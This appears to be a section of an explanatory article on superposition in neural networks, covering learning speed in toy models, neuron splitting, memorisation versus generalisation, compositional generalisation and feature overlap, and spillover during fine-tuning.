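Without superposition, the student had one dimension for each feature and learned the common features first. Feature i took a time proportional to iᵃ to learn, so the number of features learned by time t grew as t^(1/a). The remaining features accounted for most of the loss, which therefore fell as a power of t with exponent

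(a + 2b − 1)/a.

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, this exponent is only 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many training steps.

The researchers created superposition by using a fixed random matrix to compress the features into fewer dimensions, such as 512. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t for every value of a and b they tried, so doubling the number of steps roughly halved it. The random matrix mixed common and rare features, and the student learned them all at about the same rate instead of leaving the rare ones until last.

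This advantage was temporary because the compressed student had too few dimensions to copy the teacher perfectly. Its loss levelled off above zero, while the full-width student's loss could keep falling toward zero. The size of the advantage also depended on the teacher. With b = 0.5, the formula gives an exponent of 1 without superposition for any a, so compression can't improve it.

The compressed student also had a ReLU and a learned bias, which the full-width student lacked, so overlap was not the only difference between them. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent of 1 appears only with these additions, and they have no full explanation for that value. Language models also learn their feature directions, whereas the directions in these experiments were random and fixed. The result doesn't show that overlap speeds up training in language models, but it is a good reason to test whether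 it does.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving features more room. They split each neuron into two or four parts and divided its input weights among them, so that no two parts of the same neuron shared an input. This added output weights, so they removed the smallest weights elsewhere to keep the number of nonzero parameters the same. They then continued training both the original and the split network.

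In one task, a network received 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four and had to detect whether all the inputs in at least one group were on. A network with eight neurons was 78.7% accurate on test data. Splitting every neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the researchers kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

Random splits therefore gave about half the improvement on this task. One likely reason is that they often separate inputs that belong together. If a split divides the 32 inputs evenly, a given group of four stays together in only about one neuron in ten. With eight neurons, about 40% of groups would have no neuron connected to all four inputs.

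On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated features. Kong and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. Reducing collisions between features may matter more than grouping the inputs correctly, or the estimates may have missed the networks' real features.

The split networks had a higher total feature capacity, their neurons were less similar to one another, and accuracy rose along with these changes. Some of the drop in similarity is automatic, because parts of a neuron that share no inputs have perpendicular weight vectors. Networks that had the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights, but whose parts could share inputs, generally did worse than the split networks, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the improvement.

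The gains shrank as the original network became wider. Accuracy rose consistently when neurons were shared less, which suggests that sharing is not helpful in itself. However, the networks were small and none was a transformer. They were also deliberately short of neurons, so the higher test accuracy may only mean that the split networks could learn the task better. It doesn't show that they had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

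### Memorising examples and learning features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) had studied that gap earlier in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, where they trained the toy model on a limited number of examples. Each example had about ten active features out of 10,000, and the network usually had only two dimensions.

With few training examples, the network stored the examples themselves. Their activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the feature directions looked disorganised. A circle can hold any number of features that never occur together, and it can hold examples in the same way because the network processes only one at a time. This is memorisation, because an example's corner doesn't help with a new input that has a different combination of features.

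With many thousands of examples, the network instead stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the others. The five features also occur in new data, so what the network had learned about them applied there too.

Between these two extremes, adding training data first worsened and then improved performance on new data, a pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues also saw it in networks with more dimensions, and two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced it. However, Jermyn's networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original experiments, and nobody found out why.

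Jermyn also found that how often each feature had appeared in the training data was a better predictor of when the switch happens than weight decay. At several levels of sparsity, two-dimensional networks began to learn features once each one had appeared about ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. Jermyn had also considered whether the switch happens because weight decay eventually prevents the network from storing any more examples, but changing the weight decay didn't move the switch.

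The networks used superposition both when they memorised and when they generalised, so packing many vectors into a small space doesn't by itself favour generalisation. In this model, generalisation depended on whether the vectors represented features or individual examples, which depended mainly on the amount of data.

### New combinations of familiar features

A network that has learned the right features may still fail when they occur in a new combination. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on "black dog" and "white cat", which should also be able to process "black cat". This ability is called compositional generalisation, and overlap between features could plausibly harm it.

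Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that a strict form of it requires perpendicular directions. They consider a fixed network whose activation vectors feed into linear classifiers, one for each concept. The classifiers see only some of the possible combinations during training, and must meet two conditions:

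- They classify every combination correctly, including those they have not seen.
- They give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they trained on.

For on-off concepts and standard training, the activation vector must then be a sum of one vector per concept. Changing different concepts must also move the activation vector in perpendicular directions.

The two-neuron layer shows why. French has direction (1, 0) and dogs has direction (0.6, 0.8), so the four possible texts are at:

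| Text | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | (0, 0) |
| French only | (1, 0) |
| Dogs only | (0.6, 0.8) |
| French and dogs | (1.6, 0.8) |

Suppose a linear classifier for French trains on every combination except "French only". Long training pushes its boundary toward the one that leaves the widest gap between French and non-French texts. Here that boundary is halfway between (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8), so the classifier labels a text French if its first entry is above 1.1. The French text without dogs has a first entry of 1, so the classifier mislabels it as not French.

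If the dogs direction were (0, 1), the boundary would be at 0.5 and the classifier would be right about all four texts. With an overlap of 0.1, the boundary would be at 0.6 and the classifier would still be right. But if it were trained with the same overlap on every combination except "dogs only", the boundary would be at 0.5, so its probabilities would depend on the training set. In this example, any overlap violates the condition on probabilities, but only an overlap above 0.5 causes a wrong answer. Perfect consistency therefore requires exactly perpendicular directions, but a network may handle new combinations well enough without them.

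The theorem also allows little superposition because it covers every possible combination of the concepts. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need at least as many dimensions as concepts to handle all of these combinations. Sparse features avoid this limit because most combinations never occur.

Uselis and colleagues then examined pretrained image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Directions for different concepts, such as shape and colour, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Sums of concept vectors explained about 40–60% of the variance relevant to the concepts, so the activations were only partly additive.

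The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with more additive activations had higher accuracy. This supports the part of the theorem about sums of concept vectors, but it isn't evidence that perpendicular directions improve accuracy, because the researchers did not report a similar correlation between accuracy and the angles.

Lu and colleagues tested the angles more directly by estimating a direction for each concept in a combination. For each concept, they added up the absolute cosines between its direction and the others. Their score is the largest total divided by the number of concepts. For example, suppose a command combines "jump", "left" and "twice", with cosines of 0.1 between "jump" and "left", 0.3 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.2 between "left" and "twice". The totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5/3, or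 about 0.17.

Small models were trained on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands in SCAN, a benchmark of such commands. On the test commands, the models made more errors where the score was higher. Large language models showed a similar pattern on questions that require combining two facts and on factual questions in different languages. Models were more likely to combine concepts successfully when the concepts' directions were well separated.

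This is the best evidence so far that overlap harms the handling of new combinations, but it is correlational. Concepts that a model has learned badly might have both poorly separated directions and high error rates. A stronger test would change the angle between two concepts during training without changing their frequencies. In the language models, broad differences such as the type of prompt dominated the raw activations, so the researchers subtracted each group's average before measuring the angles. They also used a small validation set to choose which layer to measure.

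Perpendicular directions may not be sufficient either. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes networks that received the two coordinates of a spot as separate inputs. For coordinate pairs not seen in training, the networks could match each coordinate independently to training examples, but they did so by combining activation patterns memorised from related examples. The paper distinguishes this from compositional generalisation, which separating the features at the input was not enough to produce.

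Shi and colleagues conclude only that a general benefit of superposition is unproven. For new combinations, the evidence leans toward superposition being harmful. Interference between correlated words such as "December" and "Christmas" can still help when the words appear in their usual contexts, but expectations based on those contexts are likely to be wrong for a new combination.

### Spillover in fine-tuning

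Overlap might also matter when fine-tuning a network, or training it further on new data. Pichat and colleagues write that quasi-orthogonality lets a model learn new information with little disruption to what it has already learned, and that disruption increases as directions move away from perpendicular. They support this with citations and do not test it themselves.

Training a neuron on one feature could plausibly change its response to another because the features overlap. Suppose a neuron has weights v, and fine-tuning uses texts in which only feature i is active. Each training step adds a multiple of wᵢ to v. If this changes the neuron's response to feature i by 1, its response to feature j changes by wᵢ · wⱼ, the overlap between them. In the two-neuron layer, raising the neuron's response to French by 1 would therefore raise its response to dogs by 0.6. With random directions in 4,096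 dimensions, the typical change would be about 0.016 in either direction.

But perpendicular directions protect only features that are absent from the new data. If every fine-tuning text is both French and about dogs, each step adds a multiple of w₁ + w₃ to the weights, where w₁ is the French direction and w₃ is the dogs direction. The response to dogs changes as much as the response to French, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A test of spillover would have to separate this effect from overlap, for example by fine-tuning on French texts about many subjects. Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers, which may move the feature directions.

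Pichat and colleagues mention N-LoRA, a fine-tuning method designed to keep the changes for different tasks from colliding. Such methods separate the changes to a network's weights, which is not the same as making its feature directions perpendicular. Kozlowski and Boutyline's steering experiments are more relevant because they found spillover between overlapping semantic axes. But steering doesn't change the weights, so those results don't show how much a network forgets when it learns something new.
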